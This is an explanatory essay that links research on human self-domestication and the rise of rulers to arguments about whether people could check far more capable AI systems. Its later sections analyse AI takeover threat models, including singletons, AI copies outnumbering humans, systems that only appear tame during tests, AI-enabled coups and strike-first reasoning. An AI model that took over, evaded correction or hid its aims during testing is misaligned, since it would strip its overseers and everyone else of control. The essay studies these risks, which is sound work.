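The evidence for self-domestication comes from animals, fossils and genes, because nobody can observe the temper of people who lived 300,000 years ago. At the end of the 1950s, the Soviet biologist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing the parents only for their lack of aggression toward their keepers. According to Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut, within a few generations the foxes developed many of the other traits that domesticated mammals tend to share. These traits, which include floppy ears, shorter muzzles and smaller teeth, make up the *domestication syndrome*. If selection for tameness alone produces them, similar changes in human fossils might be a sign that our ancestors became tamer.

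The changes to the human face, teeth and brow that Wrangham relies on begin with the Jebel Irhoud fossils, a little over 300,000 years ago. Later people had lighter bodies and narrower faces, and men and women came to differ less. The anthropologist Helen Leach found in humans all four signs that archaeologists use to recognise domestic animals. But one of the four is a smaller brain, and human brains shrank only in the last 30,000 years or so, about a tenth of the time since Jebel Irhoud.

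These fossils show when human bodies changed. To connect the changes with behaviour, Wrangham points out that among living Americans, Europeans and Chinese, men with narrower faces tend to be less reactively aggressive. This correlation is weak evidence about ancestors whose whole skull had a different shape.

Injuries could give more direct evidence. Judith Beier and colleagues found injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthal and early modern human skulls, which doesn't support the idea that our species fought less. But only 21 skulls had injuries, some of which may have come from hunting, and the lighter skulls of modern humans may have broken more easily. Wrangham reasonably calls the direct evidence inconclusive.

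### What the BAZ1B study found

Some biologists trace the domestication syndrome to the neural crest, a group of cells that migrate through the early embryo and help form the face and other parts of the body. If selection for tameness makes these cells slightly fewer or slower, several traits could change together. Geneticists have found supporting evidence in cats, dogs, horses, rabbits and camels. Wrangham regards only the link with patches of unpigmented hair as well established, and calls the links with short faces and tameness plausible but unproven.

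Researchers can study the same cells in humans through Williams-Beuren syndrome, in which people lack one of the usual two copies of 28 neighbouring genes. People with the syndrome have distinctive faces and are often strikingly friendly, while people with an extra copy of these genes tend toward the opposite in both respects. *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* (Niego and Benítez-Burraco, 2019) describes the traits of people with the syndrome as "hyper-domesticated".

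Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, studied one of the 28 genes, BAZ1B. They grew neural crest cells from people with each condition and from people with neither, then reduced the activity of BAZ1B by about 40% in some cells and 70% in others. The activity of 448 other genes, including genes that shape the face, rose or fell with it. Neural crest cells also took longer to form with less BAZ1B.

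Zanella and colleagues compared these genes with the genomes of Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. Genes that respond to BAZ1B overlapped more than chance would predict with genes that have changed in our own lineage. The overlap was strongest for changes in regulatory regions, the stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. They call this the first empirical validation of the self-domestication hypothesis.

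The study is good evidence that BAZ1B influences the cells that build the face, and that genes under its control changed after our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals. It is much weaker evidence about temper, because the team studied cells in dishes and did not measure behaviour. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome are friendly, but their friendliness doesn't show that BAZ1B affects temper, because they also lack a copy of 27 other genes. One of these, GTF2I, belongs to a family of genes that researchers have linked to extreme sociability in dogs and foxes.

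Wrangham also reads too much into the result when he writes that neural crest cells migrate more slowly in our species than in Neanderthals. Nobody has tested Neanderthal cells. In the experiment, reducing BAZ1B slowed the cells of people with extra copies of the gene but sped up those of people with Williams-Beuren syndrome. Wrangham was more careful when the study appeared. According to Chiu's Chinese-language news report *基因證據指早期人類曾自我馴化 變得攻擊性較低、合作性增強*, he warned against overestimating the importance of BAZ1B because many other genes may play a part in domestication. The biologist Tecumseh Fitch doubted the parallel between human self-domestication and the domestication of animals.

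### Whether there is a domestication syndrome

Inferring tameness from faces and teeth works only if the traits of domestication syndrome reliably occur together. Tameness is the only one found in all domesticated mammals and birds, and the mix of other traits varies by species. In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that the history of the farm foxes calls Belyaev's experiment into question and undermines the idea of a syndrome.

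Wrangham replies that the traits need only occur together more often than chance would predict. That definition is reasonable but makes the hypothesis hard to test with a single species. Humans count as domesticated although their brains stayed large for most of their history, and it is unclear how many other traits would have to be missing before researchers counted the gaps as evidence against the hypothesis.

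Each trait may also have had its own cause. Softer food, for example, could have made large teeth less useful. Leach attributed domestication in humans to settled life, which changed people's diet, physical activity and surroundings. Permanent settlements are far too recent to explain the faces from Jebel Irhoud, but they may explain some later changes.

Even if our ancestors did become less aggressive, executions need not have been the reason. Women may have preferred gentler men. Gleeson and Kushnick found that men are relatively short in societies where women have higher status, which they interpreted as a sign of weaker selection for male aggression. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed that people came to need partners to get food and chose the less selfish ones. Someone choosing a partner has reason to look for goodwill as well as obedience, so partner choice would favour concern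 for others more directly than the fear of execution does.

Wrangham's objection to these explanations, and to ostracism, is that a strong man could take what he wanted by force. Stopping him probably took a coalition, but the bonobo case suggests that the coalition didn't have to kill him.

### How many executions it would take

In a passage from his 2019 book that Del Savio and Mameli quote, Wrangham concedes that nobody can work out how often Pleistocene people executed one another, or how strongly this affected selection. He cites as support the absence of ape-like alphas among foragers. But ecology may also help explain this absence, so it doesn't show that executions were common.

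Even rare executions could have had a large effect if the effect was always in the same direction. Suppose sons inherit a domineering temperament from their fathers, half of all men have it, and the risk of execution leaves these men with 0.1% fewer sons than other men. After 12,000 generations, only about one man in 160,000 would be domineering. But if domineering men also gained enough wives and food to have 0.1% more sons overall, the other men would almost disappear instead.

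Real temperament depends on many genes and on upbringing, so it would change far less neatly, but the example still shows why the missing data matter. Besides the number of executions, we would need to know how many children domineering men had before they died, and how many more they had where nobody stopped them. If some foragers lived under chiefs, as Singh and Glowacki argue, the direction of selection may have differed from place to place.

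The wish to dominate also survived, as Boehm's theory requires. Men who showed their ambition openly ran the greatest risk of execution, and those who could hide it until they were safe ran less, so the threat would favour cautious men as well as calm ones.

Killings among the Ju/'hoansi rose after 1993, when people had become reluctant to punish violence. This also suggests that inherited restraint has limits, although alcohol may explain part of the rise. Rulers whom nobody could punish are a better test of that restraint, because they inherited the same motives as their subjects.

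### Agents without this history

If enforcement did change human motives, it did so because people with other motives left fewer descendants over thousands of generations. We can infer that an agent without such ancestors, such as an AI system, would not have inherited the change. Our experience of powerful people would then be a poor guide to its behaviour, because even a tyrant usually has some of the emotions that evolved in his ancestors.

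If enforcement only made humans cautious, an agent with no evolutionary past could learn the same caution just by foreseeing that others could defeat it. It would have no reason to stay cautious once it outmatched them. Whether enforcement changed human motives or only behaviour, its history among humans gives us no grounds to expect restraint from an agent that has no evolutionary past and outmatches others.

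The history of foragers gives us no grounds to expect that a powerful AI would want rank. In Boehm's account, people inherited that wish from apes who competed for dominance, and an AI without those ancestors might not have it. Hobbes's reason for seeking power would still apply, because an AI that wants only its own safety may try to subdue anyone who could threaten it. The AI might also care about others for reasons unrelated to enforcement, but evidence of that would have to come from the AI itself.

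## What became of equality when rulers outmatched their subjects

Foragers with bows could usually kill a man who tried to rule them, but the subjects of an Egyptian pharaoh or a Chinese emperor rarely could, and they did not live as his equals. The return of hierarchy in farming societies and states is the closest human test of what happens when the many can no longer overpower those who dominate them. In a 1993 passage that P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* reproduces, Boehm wrote that the trend toward equality "somehow" reversed after the invention of agriculture. Others have proposed several explanations, and some fishing peoples became hierarchical without farming.

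### How a few could defeat many

A ruler can use stored food to support guards, as Gintis and colleagues pointed out. If each of 1,000 farming households hands over a tenth of its harvest, that feeds about 100 households that don't need to farm. Their men can train and stay together, while the farmers have to go back to their fields. How this began is less clear, since collecting the first tax already takes some force. A chief may have started with a few armed relatives, or with a job that people were willing to pay him to do, as in the model by Hooper and colleagues.

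Large populations also find it harder to unite. Boehm thought that egalitarian groups tended to stay small because they kept splitting, and that their small size let them keep control of their leaders. In a kingdom, the farmers of one valley may not know whether those in the next will join a revolt. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 guards, each ten times as strong as a farmer. Under Lanchester's square law, the guards match about 3,200 farmers who attack together. If the farmers revolt in villages of 100 and the guards fight one village after another, the guards match 100,000 farmers in total.

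The cost of weapons affects how much stronger a ruler's guard is than an ordinary subject. Any Hadza man could make a bow, but a bronze sword needed scarce metal, and a chariot needed trained horses. Iron probably had a more mixed effect, because its ore is common and ordinary people could eventually afford iron blades.

Finally, subjects may have nowhere to go. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that states arose where mountains, sea or desert enclosed good farmland, because people who lost a war could not move away and had to submit. Other people can also be the barrier. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, argue that as populations grew denser, those who held good places kept outsiders away by force, and fewer outsiders had relatives there who might let them in. They date these barriers to when foragers settled down, before farming. Having nowhere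 to go probably also weakened resistance, since failed rebels could not escape.

### When houses became unequal

Archaeologists can measure the houses in a village that left no writing, even though they cannot tell who gave orders there. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) analysed 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites, spanning more than 10,000 years. Each site had at least five houses of about the same date.

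For each site they calculated a *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one house has nearly all the space. A village with nine houses of 50 square metres and one of 240 has a Gini of about 0.25. If the big house were 675 square metres, the Gini would be 0.5.

Farming itself does not seem to have ended equality. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared Gini coefficients from the 2,000 years before and after crops became common in nine regions. Typical values stayed mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, with no reliable change after the arrival of crops, herding or animal-drawn ploughs and carts. There was a weak sign of an increase after crops, and a real change could have gone unnoticed in regions with few sites.

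Kohler and colleagues found that lasting inequality usually appeared more than a thousand years after farming began. Villages outside any hierarchy of larger and smaller settlements had an average Gini coefficient slightly below 0.25, whether or not they farmed. Almost all the increase happened where such hierarchies existed, and it was greatest in the settlements at the top. The other consistently good predictor was whether land or labour limited how much food people could produce. If labour is scarce, a family that leaves deprives the chief of workers he needs, but if good land is scarce, he can replace the family, and it may go hungry.

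Kohler and colleagues infer that the growth of political units interfered with older ways of keeping people equal, including the enforcement of egalitarian norms. Boehm's theory predicts this for groups that become too large to control their leaders. But the team measured house floors and could not observe enforcement. They also suggest that households in the top settlements gained from better trade connections and from passing wealth to their children, neither of which requires overpowering anyone.

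Hierarchy did not always lead to great inequality. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, used the same collection of sites and found that the number of levels in a political hierarchy accounted for only 16% of the variation in Ginis, or 27% among sites with at least 50 measured houses. The most unequal sites belonged to hierarchies with three or more levels, but other sites in such hierarchies were fairly equal. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended, and rose in central Mexico after the city of Teotihuacan declined. Feinman and colleagues conclude that large scale made high inequality possible, and that how people were governed helped determine whether it occurred.

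House size is also an imperfect guide to power. Great Zimbabwe, a capital in southern Africa, left strong evidence of differences in wealth, but the Gini for its house sizes was only 0.256. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* describes inequality in house size as a conservative measure of inequality in wealth. A low Gini therefore does not show that nobody ruled. Still, the long delay between the start of farming and the rise in inequality is good evidence that a storable harvest was not enough by itself to make some households much richer than others.

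### Iron, horses and large states

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested the military explanation on later and larger societies. They used a databank covering 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They tried to predict three features of each society from conditions a century earlier: its size, the number of levels in its administration, army and settlements, and how specialised its government was. They tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations.

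The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three features. In the equation for size, a society that gains both is about twice as large a century later as it would otherwise have been, and the effect grows over the following centuries. More productive farming also predicted all three. Empires of around three million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached their part of Eurasia.

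Population size did not reliably predict more levels of hierarchy or more specialised government, and neither did class divisions or dependence on grain, which rulers can seize more easily than root crops. These results count against the idea that large populations acquired rulers simply because they needed organising. They are weaker evidence on whether large populations found it harder to unite against a ruler, because the study did not measure resistance.

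*Rise of the war machines*, a separate analysis of the same databank, found that a state's size and government had no major influence on its military technology. World population, contact between regions, and the arrival of iron and horse riding mattered more. This makes it less likely that large states had better weapons because they were large. Mounted warfare also began among stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and did not immediately produce states.

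Turchin and colleagues explain their result by war between societies, in which larger and better organised states defeated or absorbed the others. Their data record which weapons a society had but not how many of its members owned them, so they cannot show that rulers used horsemen to hold down their own people. In Hawaii, several chiefdoms had competed for generations when European ships arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards, one ruler, Kamehameha, used Western weapons to defeat other chiefs and bring all the islands under his rule, which left his subjects with no rival chief to turn to.

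### When rulers needed many soldiers

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality falls as the share of the population that has to fight rises. He called this share the *military participation ratio*. A ruler who needs most men as soldiers must arm them and keep them willing to serve, so they can demand something in return. Where a few expensive specialists win the battles, everyone else has little to bargain with. Aristotle had similarly linked cavalry with oligarchy, and light infantry and navies with democracy, in the *Politics*.

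The archaeological evidence is mixed. McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, compared house sizes in fortified and unfortified settlements, using the same collection of sites as Kohler and colleagues. Between about 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, fortified settlements were as equal as the others or slightly more so. The researchers suggest that people who depended on one another for defence avoided displays of wealth. However, they found no time or place where fortified settlements were significantly more equal, so the support for Andreski is weak.

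In Southwest Asia, fortified settlements became more unequal than unfortified ones between about 4300 and 2100 BCE. The earliest fortified ones had a single wall around everybody. Later, some also had a wall around an inner district, and after the change all the sites with inner walls had Ginis above 0.55. McCoy and colleagues think that these citadels protected the richest people from their own neighbours as well as from invaders. A wall would have especially weakened a hostile coalition, because only a few attackers can get through a gate at a time.

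Fortified settlements also became more unequal in southeastern North America after about 1000 CE, especially around the large centre of Cahokia, but by 1250 the difference had disappeared. Farmers there still had plenty of land, whereas land had become scarce in Southwest Asia. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this is why inequality lasted only in Southwest Asia, but they cannot tell whether war caused inequality in either region.

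In Athens in the fifth century BCE, poor citizens rowed the warships. A writer hostile to the democracy, now known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that it was fair for them to have political power because the city's strength depended on them. But foreigners and slaves rowed too, and they could not vote. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War went on to tax high incomes more heavily than countries that did not.

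Mass armies have also served autocrats. The state of Qin conscripted huge numbers of peasants and had conquered the rest of China by 221 BCE. It rewarded successful soldiers with rank and land but gave them no say in government. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War without loosening Stalin's hold on power. Andreski partly allowed for such cases by treating soldiers' subordination to their officers as a separate factor. Conscripts can use their weapons to bargain only if they can agree among themselves to disobey.

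### Guards who could turn on the ruler

None of these rulers was personally stronger than a coalition, and the soldiers, tax collectors and cooks they relied on could refuse to work for them or kill them. David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a Roman emperor might drive his defenceless subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards through their opinions.

Followers often did turn on rulers. Joseph Saleh's *Statistical reliability analysis for a most dangerous occupation* (2019) found that 43 of the 69 Roman emperors from Augustus to Theodosius died violently, a count that includes suicides and deaths in battle. Manuel Eisner's *Killing Kings* (2011) examined 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800. About 15% were murdered, or roughly one murder for every hundred years of rule, more than thirty times the rate Lee calculated for the !Kung.

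These figures do not show how many of the killers were the ruler's own followers. Better evidence comes from the political scientist Milan Svolik's study of modern dictators, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 in coups and popular uprisings removed 32, so those who fell had much more to fear from the people around them than from crowds. Svolik's figures leave out dictators who died in office or left according to the rules, and therefore do not show how likely a dictator was to fall.

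The fall of a ruler seldom made his subjects equal. In 193 CE, soldiers of the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax, whom they were supposed to protect, and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Followers who live on taxes have good reason to replace a ruler but little reason to abolish his position, so such coups resemble the fall of a chimpanzee alpha more than the killing of a bully in a forager band.

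Subjects gained more when a ruler's followers sided with them. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on protesters mutinied the next day and joined them. The tsar abdicated within the week. Many of these soldiers were peasant conscripts, which fits Andreski's idea that a ruler who arms much of the population depends on its goodwill.

Farmers lost their equality because small, organised groups could defeat a large population that was unable to unite. These groups were themselves coalitions, whose members could desert or split, so this was not a case of one individual outmatching every possible coalition. A ruler had to keep enough members satisfied, so even a tyrant shared some of what he took. No known ruler has been able to do without followers, but one whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might.

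## The view that no coalition could check a far stronger AI

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. Several writers on AI argue that a sufficiently capable system would not need human help, and that people could not stop it even if they all acted together.

### One agency with no rivals

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be an AI or a tyrant, but also a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The last of these would resemble a forager ethos extended to the whole world.

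A singleton could also form when one agency gains a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and uses it to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. He thought the leading project's chance of gaining one would depend largely on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a rival six months behind would have no time to respond. If the change took decades, several projects would probably stay close together.

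In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would have goals its makers did not intend and would kill everyone while pursuing them. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book, they say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate or several will coexist, but they think people would lose either way.

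One argument for this view is an analogy with a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Humans would predictably soon hold nearly all the power, even if nobody could predict the date of their revolution. The analogy makes it plausible that control passes to the more capable party. It is weaker evidence about what that party then does, because humans already have their own uses for a city and, unlike AIs, did not get their aims from a weaker party trying to make them helpful.

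Several AIs might restrain one another without protecting people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from a hen to steal from his neighbours. AIs might likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might also be able to inspect one another's minds or jointly build a new AI that they all trust, while people could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

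In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, weak players refuse to join a strong one because nobody can make a binding promise. That assumption would fail for AIs that could verify one another's intentions, though it would still hold for people. But the example of the hen leaves out the power gained by seizing property. In Gavrilets's model, a bystander helps a robbery victim because the loot would make the robber a stronger competitor. A second AI might object to the seizure of human property for the same reason.

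### Copies as numbers

The combat models favour people if the AI fights alone, but an AI can run many copies of itself. Under Lanchester's square law, one agent facing eight billion opponents at once would need 64 billion billion times their average strength to match them. Even under the linear law, it would need eight billion times their average strength.

Under Lanchester's square law, a million defenders and ten million AI copies are evenly matched when each copy has a hundredth of a defender's strength. Under his linear law, each copy needs a tenth. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety research, estimated in 2022 that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. He concluded that AIs could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. His estimate relied on uncertain forecasts of how much computing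 power training would take.

Numbers matter in these models only if each fighter can do some harm. AI copies that can write but cannot control weapons, machines or computer networks would add little in a fight, however many there were. Whether AI systems could outmatch anyone therefore depends partly on how much they rely on hardware that people control.

Copies of an AI may also co-operate better than people do. People facing a bully are tempted to leave the danger to others, but a copy that cares only about a common goal is not. It might accept its own deletion if other copies carried on.

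In the gossip model by Calmettes and Weiss, a coalition's strength falls quickly as it grows, because gossip takes time. If the gossip factor can be at most 1, then 15,000 men with a score of 5 each have a combined strength of only about 7.5, not 75,000. Real armies are far more effective than that because they have officers and rules, which the model leaves out. But people do find it hard to organise in large numbers, and copies of an AI that exchanged information quickly and already agreed on a goal would find it much easier.

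All this assumes that the copies stay united. Yudkowsky and Soares define a single AI as any amount of powerful machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as it grows, so its copies do not fight one another by definition. Real copies might not meet this definition, because different instructions or experiences might lead them to want different things. The advantage of numbers would then no longer belong to one side.

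### What these writers take from human evolution

Bostrom points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and states to global institutions, and thinks extending it leads to a singleton. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Since other people's brains resembled their own, they could do this by imagining themselves in another's place. On this account, we wince at other people's pain because the imagining is not fully separate from our own feelings. They describe friendship as a "distant echo" of the need for allies in a tribe.

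They do not expect an AI's training to take the same shortcut, because an AI does not begin with a humanlike brain that it can use as a template for others. They call their story a decent guess and admit it is oversimplified. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that a mind could get the benefits that kindness gave our ancestors without being kind, for example by calculating which alliances to keep.

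This fits Boehm's account of conscience fairly well. If conscience spread partly because people underestimated the risk of getting caught, an agent that estimated the risk accurately would have less use for a conscience. But the two supplements and Bostrom's note don't mention bands that jointly resisted or killed their bullies. These writers use evolution to explain why people are kind. Anyone who concludes from Boehm or Wrangham that an unchecked AI would dominate is therefore extrapolating from humans, and is combining separate claims about deterrence, selection and retaliation, which depend on different gaps in power.

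### Deterrence against an agent that would win

A threat to remove an AI stops working once the AI can defeat any coalition, even if it is not invulnerable. But a coalition that is sure to lose may still do enough damage to make war a bad choice for the AI. Suppose an AI controls 60 of the world's 100 units of resources and could seize the rest in a war it was certain to win. If the war destroyed 50 units, the AI would end up with 50 and would do better to keep the peace. If the war destroyed only 10, it would end up with 90 and would do better to fight.

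Deterrence therefore weakens once the gap is large, but it ends only when the gap is so great that no coalition could seriously harm the AI, and the AI knows this. An AI that was unsure of its strength would have reason to be careful, as a bully does when he doesn't know how many neighbours will oppose him.

A far stronger AI might show some restraint even if no one could defeat or damage it. Henry Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If people could flee to rival AIs, the AIs would have to compete for them. An AI that controlled everyone would have an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, much as a king is richer if his peasants can afford seed. Even an AI with no long-term stake might pay for what it wants, because people could otherwise refuse to produce it.

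If a single AI ruled, its self-interest would protect people only while they were worth the resources they use. Suppose a person produces 10 units a year and needs 4 to live, which leaves 6 for the AI. If a machine using the same land and energy produces 50 and needs 10, it leaves 40, so the AI gains 34 a year by replacing the person. As its machines improve, the AI has less self-interested reason to protect people.

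The same problem affects the hope that AIs would trade with us. Sceptics often reply that people do not trade with ants, and the usual explanation is that we are too powerful to need to. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues instead that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning places we cannot reach, and that the main obstacle is that we cannot talk to them. AIs could talk to us, so a bargain would be possible, but an AI would have reason to accept one only if it needed what people offered and could not get it more easily by force.

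### Selection when nobody can remove the domineering

In Wrangham's account, domineering men left fewer descendants because others killed them. Similar selection against domineering AI systems would be impossible if people could never shut them down, but it can also fail when people win every confrontation. Suppose people find and shut down 10% of domineering systems in each generation, while the survivors make 20% more copies than other systems do. The ratio of domineering systems to others is then multiplied by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, each generation, so domineering systems spread without any of them having to outmatch a coalition.

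*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. At present, however, developers decide which systems to copy and discard those that perform badly in tests. This is closer to Belyaev's breeding of foxes for tameness than to natural selection. It could favour tame systems, but also systems that only appear tame during tests, just as the threat of execution may have favoured men who hid their ambition.

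Competition between AI systems could favor worse values even if each system began with good ones. In a talk about the long-term future, Carlsmith argued that systems which care about beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" ones that seek only growth and power. A singleton could stop this competition, and Bostrom counts the ability to prevent harmful evolution among its advantages. But it would also end selection against domineering agents. The motives it had when it took control might then last indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly instead of passing its traits to varied offspring.

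### No later round

Agents who meet repeatedly have a reason to behave well now, since those they cheat can retaliate later. Suppose two parties each get 3 points in every round they co-operate, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, which makes ten rounds on average. If both always co-operate, each gets 30 points on average. A party that cheats gets 5 in the first round, but if the victim retaliates, it gets only 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If the first betrayal leaves the victim permanently powerless, the cheat can take 5 in every round, for a total of 50.

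In this example, a party should co-operate if it thinks the chance that its victim could still retaliate is above about 56%. In *AI rights for human safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use formal models to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that, by default, people and AIs with conflicting goals would each do best by permanently disempowering the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. A party that expects to fall behind has a particular reason to strike early, much as Hobbes thought fear would drive equals to subdue one another.

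Even a large advantage would not rule out later challenges to an AI if others could recover, so the advantage would have to last. A human tyrant sleeps, falls ill and eventually dies, as Stalin did. An AI would not age, and Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever. But a short-lived advantage could be enough if the AI used it to disable every rival or kill everyone who might become one.

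Bostrom also lists ways the world now recovers from a bad state. Its people can emigrate, other states can invade or overtake it, and successful societies elsewhere can inspire a revolution. None of these would work against a singleton, because there would be nothing outside it. Even if people could leave, an AI singleton might not need them to stay.

### Ruling without followers

A few people could also use AI to keep dominating others without the co-operation that Hart thought even the strongest man needs. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how leaders of companies or governments might seize power in this way. They are most concerned about AI systems that replace soldiers and officials and obey one person, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the systems most capable of planning, weapons design or hacking.

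Replacing people with AI systems would remove several checks that brought down earlier rulers. A coup usually needs many participants, any of whom might expose it. If twenty people know of a plot and each has a 5% chance of revealing it, it stays secret only about 36% of the time. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people know, it stays secret about 86% of the time. After the coup, a ruler with an AI army would not depend on conscripts, so Andreski's military participation ratio would fall almost to zero. A mutiny like the one in Petrograd could then happen only if the AI systems themselves refused to fire.

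This danger requires a much smaller gap than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The systems would have to be capable of replacing soldiers, police and officials, but not of defeating all of humanity. Other states might still oppose the ruler, so a coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton. The remedies also differ, since the problem is whom the systems obey. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any one person sole control.

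The ruler would still depend on the aims of his AI systems, much as Hume's emperor depended on the opinions of his guards. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the systems and cannot easily use people to control them. If the systems mutinied, they could replace the ruler with an AI that no longer needed a human ruler.

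In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that if there were only a handful of superintelligent systems, they would effectively control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. He put the chance of a better future, with international agreements and democratic decisions about what the systems should value, at about 25 to 30%. That figure is a personal judgement, but the choice of the systems' aims would matter a great deal if nobody could correct them afterwards.

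### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they were "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be bound by the laws of humanity to treat them gently but not, strictly speaking, by justice. They could own nothing without our permission, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us. He thought rules of justice exist because they are useful to people of roughly equal power, and that they would be useless between such unequal parties.

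Hume wrote that people stand in this position towards animals, and that Europeans had imagined they stood in it towards American Indians, which led them to throw off justice and "even humanity". The second example is a warning that people who think they owe others no justice may not treat them humanely either. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that animals have only the legal protections that suit human values and tastes, such as limited laws for pets and ecosystems.

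If an AI outmatched everyone, Hume's argument would put people in the position of his weak creatures, but the AI might still treat them well. In claiming that justice would be useless, Hume counts only what the stronger party gains from it. An AI that cared about people would also count what they gained. People gain a great deal from secure rules, because they can plan their lives, build houses and raise children more easily if they know that nobody, however well-meaning, will suddenly take what they have. An AI that cared about them would therefore have reason to keep its promises, even if nobody could punish it for breaking them.

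Much then depends on what the agent cares about. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts ordinary decency with Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. He argues that a strict utilitarian could be equally dangerous to existing people, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure and their atoms would produce more if arranged differently. He thinks nice agents give direct weight to what others want, so a creature's wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill it. They also respect boundaries, and do not take over a neighbour's land merely because they could use it better.

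According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky thinks that only "hard power, and ethics" make boundaries hold, and that AIs would have all the power and none of the ethics. Carlsmith partly disagrees. He expects stages on the way to very advanced AI when people and AIs are close enough in power for both to benefit from co-operation. He also thinks that people often do have the ethics. When Yudkowsky asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine himself trapped inside a computer run by slow-moving aliens, both accepted that Fridman would not simply slaughter them to escape, because he cared what happened to them, even though they could not have stopped him.

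The history of foragers cannot show whether an AI could have such motives, because that depends on its design and training. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a blog post, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence carries a significant risk of extinction, but suggests that people might design one to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble agent would accept that its judgement might be wrong. This could give it a reason to leave people and other systems strong enough to stop it, and to give up a decisive advantage even if it meant to use that advantage kindly.

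## The view that coalitions could still check powerful AI systems

Not everyone expects an AI to become so strong that it has no coalition to fear. Some think AI systems would hold one another back. Others point out that an AI needs chips and electricity, that governments and inspectors can act before it becomes too strong, or that AI systems and people would gain more from trade than from war.

### How close the leading systems are

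The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Time magazine in 2024 that if some AI systems behaved badly, smarter and better ones would take them down, as police do with criminals. This would work only if the well-behaved systems were strong enough to win, alone or together, which is more likely if no system is far ahead of the rest.

In Epoch AI's figures up to May 2026, the strongest publicly available models from four American companies scored within about four points of one another on an index that combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so four points is between three and four months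 of progress.

Other developers were not much further behind. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. From January 2026, the best of these models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. The gap may be longer than four months, since OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

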